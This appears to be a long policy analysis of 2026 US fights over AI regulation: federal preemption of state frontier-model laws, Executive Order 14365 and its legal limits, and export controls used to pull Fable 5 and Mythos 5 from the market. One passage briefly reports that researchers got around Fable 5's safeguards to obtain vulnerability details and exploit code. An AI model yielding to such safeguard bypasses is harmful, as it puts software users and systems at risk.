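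A speaker can stop a bill by leaving it off the schedule. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Members can bypass the speaker with a discharge petition, but this takes 218 signatures, and majority-party members have to defy their leaders to sign.

Congress has made more progress on narrower subjects. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or distribute them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). That bill concerns an identifiable victim and an act that hardly anyone defends, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would impose costs on some of the country's most valuable companies to prevent harms that have mostly not happened.

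### National rules or state rules

Supporters of preemption most often cite the cost of complying with many different laws. The argument is good for laws like Colorado's, which reach ordinary businesses, but weaker for the three states' frontier laws, which are similar to one another and apply mainly to companies that can afford to meet the earliest of their reporting deadlines.

The argument from interstate effects is better. A developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country, so if California forced a company to delay a release, people in Texas might have to wait too, although they don't elect California's legislature. A disaster caused by a model could also hurt people in states that had no say over its safety rules. These problems are reasons for Congress to set rules, but they don't justify blocking state rules before it does.

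The federal government also has expertise that states would find hard to match, including classified knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons. California sends its incident reports to an emergency services office, which has a much broader job. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety in public, rather than leave it "buried inside the national security apparatus". But federal expertise depends on funding and legal authority, and the June draft would have ended CAISI's authority after three years.

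Opponents of preemption can point to Congress's record. Any duties in a federal bill are uncertain until it passes, while SB 53 is already in force. Carson also argued that the June draft would turn the current minimum standard into a "federal ceiling". If Congress set that ceiling too low, raising it would take another bill, which would face the same committees and filibuster. A state legislature can usually amend its law much sooner.

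An expiry date reduces this danger. Under the June draft, the states would regain their powers after three years unless supporters of preemption won a new vote, whereas under a permanent ban the states would have to persuade Congress to restore them. Developers would still get three years without new state rules on development, and their models might change a great deal in that time.

States can also test different rules before Congress chooses one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with international rules and calls the states "laboratories of democracy". For example, after Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement, the June draft proposed outside verification nationwide. But CSIS found that the most demanding state bills have failed, while those that resembled companies' existing practices have passed. States have therefore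 produced some evidence about disclosure, but almost none about release bans or strict safety standards.

These arguments favour a national minimum, with preemption limited to subjects that federal rules cover. They give little support to a plan like the White House's, which would have removed state laws on AI development without replacing them with similar duties.

### Campaign money and polls

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a federal framework over separate state laws. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

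Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, set up Public First to support candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy group, Public First Action. As with SB 1047, Anthropic had a commercial interest in rules close to its existing practices, but the donation may also reflect its views on safety.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Some of its ads attacked him over work that Palantir, his former employer, did for immigration authorities. Voters might have opposed him because of that work without objecting to the RAISE Act, so votes in the race are poor evidence of their views on AI regulation. The attack could still have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring AI bills.

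Safety groups used similar tactics against their potential allies. In June, days before Trahan published the draft with Obernolte, Americans for Responsible Innovation began running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". Trahan's narrower July bill followed both the advertisements and criticism from groups such as Public Knowledge, so it is hard to know how much the advertisements mattered.

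Polls suggest that the public wants AI rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The question did not cover whether Congress or the states should write the rules. In YouGov polling for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, voters opposed blocking state AI laws by about three to one. The institute had campaigned against preemption, so its wording of the question calls for some caution.

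*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports, citing NBC's exit polls, that more than half of voters in the November 2026 elections called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because that figure combines two issues, it would include both voters worried about a data centre raising electricity bills and voters worried about biological weapons. It does not show what either group thinks about preemption.

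### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers in November, so from January they will control the early veto points, choosing the committee chairs and deciding what reaches the floor. Republicans will find it much harder to pass a moratorium on state AI laws that imposes no federal duties, because they can no longer put one in a budget bill on their own, as they did in 2025.

Senate Democrats were still deciding what to do with that control. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, proposed requiring independent evaluations of leading AI companies and making developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates asking for a plan they could start on their first day. His letter also suggests a select committee on AI and a possible ban on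 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Hickok and Rotenberg want the new leader to hold public hearings. They think Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 by doing much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors.

A new majority would find it easier to schedule votes than to win them. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to have at most 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of the House and, if all 100 senators voted, 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans.

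Trahan's November proposal for floor preemption would leave stricter state laws in force. That should appeal to Democrats who want to protect state laws, but it gives up much of the uniformity that attracted Republicans to the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted federal duties in exchange for a single national standard. If Congress sets only a minimum standard, Republicans like him will have less reason to vote for those duties.

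## The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after Republican leaders dropped preemption from the defence bill. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directs federal officials to act against "onerous" state laws until Congress enacts one. A draft leaked in November had criticised SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion", but the signed version singles out only Colorado's law, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025). Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, still thought the administration would probably target SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

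The order relies on five instruments, two of which involve agencies largely independent of the Cabinet departments. These are the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

| Instrument | Deadline | What must follow before a state law stops applying | Progress in 2026 |
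|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | A judge blocks the law | Formed 9 January; the department backed xAI in two lawsuits |
| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | 11 March 2026 | Another agency or a court acts against a listed law | Still unpublished on 29 April |
| Conditions on broadband and other grants | 11 March 2026 for broadband | The state gives up its law to get the money | Rules for part of the broadband money in September |
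| FCC disclosure standard | 90 days after the list to open a proceeding | The FCC adopts a binding rule and the courts uphold it | Deadline depends on the list |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | A court finds that the law conflicts with the FTC Act | Proposed 1 July; comments closed 31 July |

### Why an order cannot preempt state law

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can have wider legal force if it uses a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, but no statute lets the president cancel state AI laws, so California would not break any law by ignoring the December order.

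Trump's order rests on a policy goal. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected a stronger claim of presidential power, which was based on a treaty. President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's ruling requiring them to review the cases of 51 Mexican nationals. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas because Congress had not turned the treaty obligation into domestic law.

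Trump's order leaves direct preemption to Congress and commissioned the legislative recommendations published in March 2026 for that purpose. Officials must carry out the order's other measures "consistent with applicable law", so each measure needs legal authority from outside the order.

### The Commerce Department's list

The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying onerous state laws. The evaluation had to include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Colorado's law was the obvious candidate for the first group. Frontier laws such as SB 53 could fall into the second because they require developers to publish safety documents.

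Listing a law does not make it less enforceable, but other parts of the order depend on the list. Commerce can use it to refer laws to the Justice Department, states with listed laws are supposed to lose access to some broadband money, and the FCC's 90-day period starts only when the list appears.

S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) reported in early March that Commerce's list was due by the 11th and would probably include laws in Colorado, Illinois and New York. Commerce had still not published it seven weeks after the deadline, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). It is unclear whether the department has published it since.

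### The Justice Department in court

Under the order, the "sole responsibility" of the Justice Department's new AI Litigation Task Force was to challenge state AI laws. The task force would have to persuade a federal judge that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

Its first case was a suit that xAI filed against Colorado on 9 April 2026 over SB 24-205, the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It asked the court to declare the law invalid and block its enforcement (PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026)).

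The Justice Department (2026) argued that SB 24-205 violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and used neither of the grounds that the order spells out. The department objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

If software for ranking job applicants recommends fewer women than men, the developer could add points to every woman's score, but that would treat applicants differently because of their sex. The department could argue that Colorado's law pushed companies towards such adjustments. But the developer could also remove an irrelevant criterion, such as an unbroken work history, without considering anyone's sex. A broad ruling against Colorado could also have put part of federal employment law in doubt, because it has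 restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects since the 1970s. The Colorado law's exemption for diversity was easier to challenge because it openly allowed some discrimination.

Colorado replaced the law in May, after a judge had temporarily blocked enforcement but before any court reached these questions.

In August, the department made its next known filing, a statement of interest in xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The technology produces fake nude images of real people. A statement of interest lets the federal government give its views without joining a case as a party.

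Neither case involved a frontier law. In November the department created a second AI task force, but that group coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this that states may not unduly burden such commerce even when Congress has passed no law, a principle called the dormant Commerce Clause. Trump draws on this principle in his order when he objects that some state laws regulate beyond state borders. Andreessen Horowitz had similarly argued in September 2025 that proposals like the RAISE Act would burden the national market while doing little for safety.

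*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes this difficult to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, even if the farm was in another state. Almost all the pork eaten in California came from elsewhere, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The Supreme Court let the ban stand, and all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls business outside the state. The Court was most concerned with laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders. SB 53 can hardly favour Californian businesses, since many of the companies it regulates are headquartered there.

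The administration could look for support in the justices' separate opinions. Six of them kept an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down a law that treats everyone equally if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Five thought the pork producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against the producers because she did not think judges could weigh financial costs against moral benefits. The government could argue that an AI safety law is different because deaths and property damage are at least measurable in principle.

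It could also argue that an AI developer has less choice than a pig farmer, who can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere. A company that must change how it trains a frontier model may have to change the model it sells everywhere.

Bullock considers these arguments unlikely to succeed against the best-known state AI laws. In *Pike*, Arizona had required a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state to protect the reputation of Arizona fruit. The Court distinguished this from safety regulation, where it had long accepted local rules. Weighing the RAISE Act's benefits against its burdens is a policy judgement, which New York's legislature has already made.

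The current frontier laws also impose only a small burden. Most of the largest developers already wrote safety frameworks, and publishing one does not stop a company from selling its model in Texas. The argument would be stronger against a release ban like the one in SB 1047, which might have led a company to withhold a model from the whole country. Even then, a judge would have to find that the burden of delaying a product clearly outweighed the benefit of preventing a mass-casualty attack.

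The task force's other stated ground, preemption by existing regulations, is weak because there are few federal AI regulations. Bullock adds that companies with a good preemption claim against a costly state law could challenge it in court themselves, so the Justice Department is likely to find few strong cases until federal agencies write more rules.

### The First Amendment argument

Free speech challenges may threaten frontier AI laws more than interstate commerce challenges do, because these laws mainly require companies to publish and report information. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it.

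Courts usually allow a state to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, under a standard from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The administration could argue that SB 53's safety framework requires more than factual information, because a developer must explain how it judges catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree. The state can also seek fines if the company makes false statements about that risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, kept on hold a state requirement that online companies assess and report the risk of their services exposing children to harmful material, objecting that the state was making companies give opinions about harmful speech.

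A frontier developer's report on whether someone could steal its model weights has little to do with the value of anyone's speech. SB 53 also leaves the developer free to decide what its framework contains. Incident reports and test results look like ordinary facts about a product, so the requirements to disclose them should be the easiest to defend. The requirement to describe catastrophic risk is more open to challenge, and a court could strike it down while leaving the others in force.

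xAI made a broader claim in Colorado by arguing that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). If courts accepted that, rules on what a model may produce would be harder to defend, whether they came from a state or from the federal government. This would cause trouble for the administration too, since the FTC wants to police models for ideological distortion.

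### Broadband money and other grants

States will not need all of the $42.45 billion in the BEAD programme to build broadband networks. Bullock put the remainder, known as non-deployment funds, at more than $21 billion. States had planned to use this money for other purposes, but in June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, withdrew its approval of those plans.

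The December order directed NTIA to make states with listed AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also instructed every federal agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money, a period that could last several years.

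Two Supreme Court decisions set the main limits on using grants this way. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court accepted the condition because Congress had stated it clearly, it related to the money's purpose (safe travel), and the sum was too small to force states to comply. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away all existing Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the programme. Medicaid grants made up more than 10% of the average state's budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts compared the threat to "a gun to the head".

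The administration has the better argument on the size of the threat. California's BEAD grant is worth $1.4 billion, less than half of 1% of the state's annual budget of more than $300 billion. The December order also addresses relatedness by requiring NTIA to explain how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws could harm broadband projects and AI services that need fast networks. But the connection is thin, because a rural household needs a cable or a satellite dish to get online, and neither depends on whether OpenAI publishes a safety framework.

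The administration's bigger difficulty is that Congress wrote the conditions in both cases. The 2021 statute that created BEAD does not mention AI laws, and NTIA divided the money among the states in 2023, before Trump's order. NTIA can cite its statutory power to approve other uses of the funds that serve the programme's goals, but that power more naturally covers what a state does with the money, such as training technicians, than what its legislature does about AI. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against an earlier Trump order that threatened to withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorised the president to withhold the money. The Senate's rejection of Cruz's broadband condition in July 2025 makes it even harder to argue that Congress has approved a condition on AI laws.

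NTIA has been slow to decide what to do with the money. At the end of June 2026, about $20 billion was still on hold, and the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September, NTIA assigned some of the money to a new round of bidding for broadband projects and put off a decision on other uses (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). States were still waiting for that decision at the end of the month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

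California then tried to take the federal money while keeping its own laws. Advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse its $1.4 billion in case the terms displaced state regulations. It accepted the grant in early November but disputed the conditions (Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The state's letter did not persuade NTIA (Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). California said it wanted to keep enforcing its rules on net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and on the duty of some telephone companies to serve anyone in their area. The dispute did not involve SB 53, but California could use the same approach if NTIA set a condition on AI laws.

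### The FCC and the limits of agency preemption

A federal agency can preempt state law by issuing a valid regulation under a power that Congress gave it. The December order directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. This proceeding is the order's most direct threat to the frontier laws, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure rules. Opening it would not itself displace state law, because the FCC would normally still have to propose a rule, consider public comments and adopt a final version, which states could challenge in court.

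In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had already told the FCC to consider whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work under the Communications Act of 1934, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025).

The FCC tried to make states use its accounting method when they set prices for local telephone calls, arguing that the states' methods undermined its national policy of encouraging investment and competition. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled for the states because Congress had left local calls to them. It held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power, even if the agency has a good policy reason.

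AI developers are even further from the FCC's usual responsibilities than local telephone companies. The FCC does not regulate banks or hospitals, even though bank transfers and medical records travel over communications networks just as a chatbot's answers do. The commission could try to rely on a section of the Communications Act that lets it override state requirements that effectively prohibit telecommunications services, but it would have to show that requiring a company to publish a safety framework keeps the company from offering such a service.

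A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applied similar reasoning to the internet in 2019. The FCC had given up its authority to impose net neutrality rules on broadband providers and then tried to stop states from imposing their own. The court held that the commission could not bar state rules in an area it had no authority to regulate. In 2024, the Supreme Court also ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Unless Congress gives the FCC power over AI models, a disclosure rule that preempts state laws would probably fail.

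### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC has a firmer starting point because its statute covers deceptive practices in most industries, including AI. The commission (2026) voted 2–0 to approve a proposed statement based on the idea that users expect an AI system to pursue their goals accurately. A company could deceive users by secretly steering its model's answers towards an ideological aim. The FTC argues that a state law requiring such steering conflicts with the federal ban on deception and is preempted by it.

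The FTC applies this argument to both Colorado's original law and its replacement. It worries that companies could be liable for discrimination by their customers and might alter a model's outputs to avoid that liability. But its argument has a gap, because under the proposal a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them the truth about its model's aims. An employer could use software affected by Colorado's rules as long as the developer prominently explained how it worked. The developer could then obey both state and federal law, so the two would not directly conflict.

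Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State* (2026) describes a better argument for the commission. The FTC could claim that Colorado's law pressures developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to explain, which makes hidden distortion more likely and so obstructs the purpose of the federal ban. The argument would still be weak, because many anti-discrimination rules call for testing and record-keeping, which make a system's behaviour easier to disclose.

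The theory provides little basis for challenging frontier laws. SB 53 does not specify what companies' models should answer, and requiring companies to publish their safety practices does not force them to deceive anyone.

The proposal has also drawn free speech objections. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the FTC that judging which AI answers are accurate enough would make the government an arbiter of viewpoints. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) cites Supreme Court rulings that the Constitution protects video games and social media companies' choices about what to display. The FTC can reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading statements made to sell a product. That is a good answer when a company advertises a neutral model and secretly programs it to favour one side, but it works less well if the company has made no such promise and the FTC infers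 one from what users supposedly expect.

Even a final policy statement would not bind states. It would describe how the commission reads its statute, and a judge deciding whether Colorado's law was valid could disagree.

### What the exemptions cover

The order contains exemptions for child safety, most rules on data centres and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own use of AI. Several accounts treat these as limits on the whole order. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, wrote for example that the order "does not touch" state laws on the exempt subjects.

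The exemptions appear only in the part of the order that commissioned a proposal for Congress, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Officials may still choose to leave such laws alone, and the White House has said it will not target state laws that protect children or consumers or prevent fraud. The Minnesota case raises doubts about that assurance, since fake nude images of real people are a harm that a consumer or child-protection law might address.

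The gap matters for legislators who hope to protect a frontier bill by adding safeguards for children. The Utah bill that the White House called "unfixable" included such safeguards. Bullock anticipated that states could rewrite many disputed AI laws as child-safety measures, which would be a problem for the administration.

### Courts as a late veto point

A court can quickly block a signed state law by suspending enforcement while the case continues. Opponents need to persuade only one judge at first, whereas a preemption bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. An appeals court can reverse that decision, but a company may avoid the law's requirements for months in the meantime.

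Legislators can vote against a bill because it is expensive or badly timed, but a judge needs a legal reason to block a state law. Courts are supposed to uphold even a foolish law if the Constitution and federal statutes allow it.

Courts can also block the December order at almost every point where it would have legal effect. A state that lost a grant over its AI law could sue the agency responsible, and so could a state facing a preemptive FCC rule. But judges generally need a definite decision to review. Until Commerce lists a state's law or NTIA refuses the state money, the state has little to challenge, although its legislators may already be worried about the cost of passing a bill.

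### Evidence that the threat deterred legislators

The clearest example comes from Tennessee, where Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, promoted a bill on 24 March 2026 that would regulate both frontier models and companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. About two weeks later, he supported an amendment that removed the frontier rules. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* attributes the change to White House intervention. That explanation is more convincing than a general loss of interest in regulating AI, because the change was quick and the chatbot rules survived.

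In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funding. Even a legislator who put the chance of this at one in ten would face an expected loss of $90 million, which is a lot to risk for a bill with uncertain benefits. MultiState also reports that frontier bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed after federal pressure. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) found that Republican legislators in several states wanted to pass AI safety bills but feared angering the White House.

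Fear of losing broadband money is hard to separate from fear of Trump. A Republican might drop a bill to avoid a primary challenge, even if the threat to withhold the money would never survive in court. Some of these bills might have failed anyway, as most bills do.

Elsewhere the order had little visible effect. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois and Connecticut passed new AI laws the following spring. When the Associated Press asked about Trump's threat, the Illinois bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, replied that "we're pretty independent", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in the same report that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. In December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group,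 found that state AI regulation had expanded and attracted interest from both parties (Jones, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, 2026).

The number of state AI bills is a weak measure of whether the order deterred legislators. The count includes bills that sponsors later gutted and omits those that legislators decided not to write. It also combines frontier bills with rules on chatbots and children, which the White House mostly tolerated. If a state passed several chatbot laws because frontier regulation had become too risky, the count would rise despite the deterrence.

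Colorado is a mixed case. The state weakened its law three weeks after the Justice Department went to court, but Polis and the industry had wanted changes since 2024. Federal involvement probably helped determine the timing and may have weakened the sponsors' position, although xAI's lawsuit would have put pressure on them anyway.

The evidence suggests the order discouraged frontier laws mainly in Republican-led states. Bullock had expected this, partly because rural conservative states need broadband money more than California or New York do, and partly because their politicians have more reason to avoid a conflict with Trump. If so, the order has had the least effect on the states where the largest AI companies already face frontier laws. But it may have kept those laws from spreading to Republican states. If they had spread, senators from those states would have had their own states'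 laws to defend when Congress next voted on preemption.

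## Federal control of model releases without a new statute

Trump's December 2025 order could not displace a state law without help from Congress, a court or an agency. Presidents have found it easier to restrain developers directly, using powers Congress granted years earlier for other purposes. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to take two of the world's most capable AI models off the market. No state frontier law lets an official remove a model from the market because it seems dangerous.

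### Biden's reporting duty

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, their protection of model weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make a model cause harm. The order did not let officials stop a release. Its threshold was 10²⁶ operations, as in SB 1047 and the later state laws. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industries that matter to national defence.

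The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when Biden left office. Trump did not need a vote in Congress to revoke Biden's executive order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Voluntary access before release

Trump signed his own order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about cybersecurity. It directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

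Developers of those models can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though many accounts describe it as 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government could start testing in early August. A draft of the order had suggested up to 90 days, which industry representatives thought would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

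The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, so the disclaimer did not stop the Commerce Department from restricting a model under export law ten days later.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers Trump's order a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's because it calls for a test to determine when a model has become dangerous. Such a test would also answer one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that the bill used training cost and computing power to decide which models it covered. However, the test is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it measures the right thing, and it covers only hacking.

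### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

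Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same code, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason for the controls, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

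Anthropic negotiated with the government for the next two weeks and trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

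In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing them and did not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal.

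### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the model's release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. The company planned a general release within weeks, and wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

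OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but the release came two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to think the government could compel it to cooperate. Lamont's veto threats in Connecticut had worked similarly.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the two cases as proof that the June order in effect created an involuntary preapproval system. The timing supports this view for OpenAI, although a source told Axios that the company had already been working with the administration on the release. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence about the order because Lutnick used a different legal power.

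### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two sources of authority Lutnick cited. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a Commerce regulation, lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if its product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

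The regulation concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's letter covered all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave some factual support to the worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide requirement.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Under Commerce Department rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or source code. The department treated remote use of software as outside export controls in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters did not think the department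 already had it.

The department's best reply is that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the compiled version, but the rules still do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government's argument would be much stronger for employees who can handle the weights themselves.

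The 2018 law also sets up an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls, told a House hearing in July that the decision on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global.

### What review a company can seek

A company in Anthropic's position can apply for a licence or appeal within the Commerce Department. Appeals normally go to the under secretary, who in this case worked for the official who had signed the letter.

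The department's export control decisions are harder to challenge in court than most agency decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, which judges usually apply to check whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. If a court accepted that a model or its answers are protected speech, it might also require the government to set clear standards and decide promptly before it could block a release.

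Anthropic complied and negotiated. Defying the letter would have been dangerous, because wilful violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to rule. Just Security had written that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. But a restriction can have its intended effect within 18 days, before a court decides whether it is legal.

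### What remains secret about the framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it by September, while the government had largely left out open-source developers. A small developer could therefore find it harder than OpenAI would to plan a release that satisfied the government.

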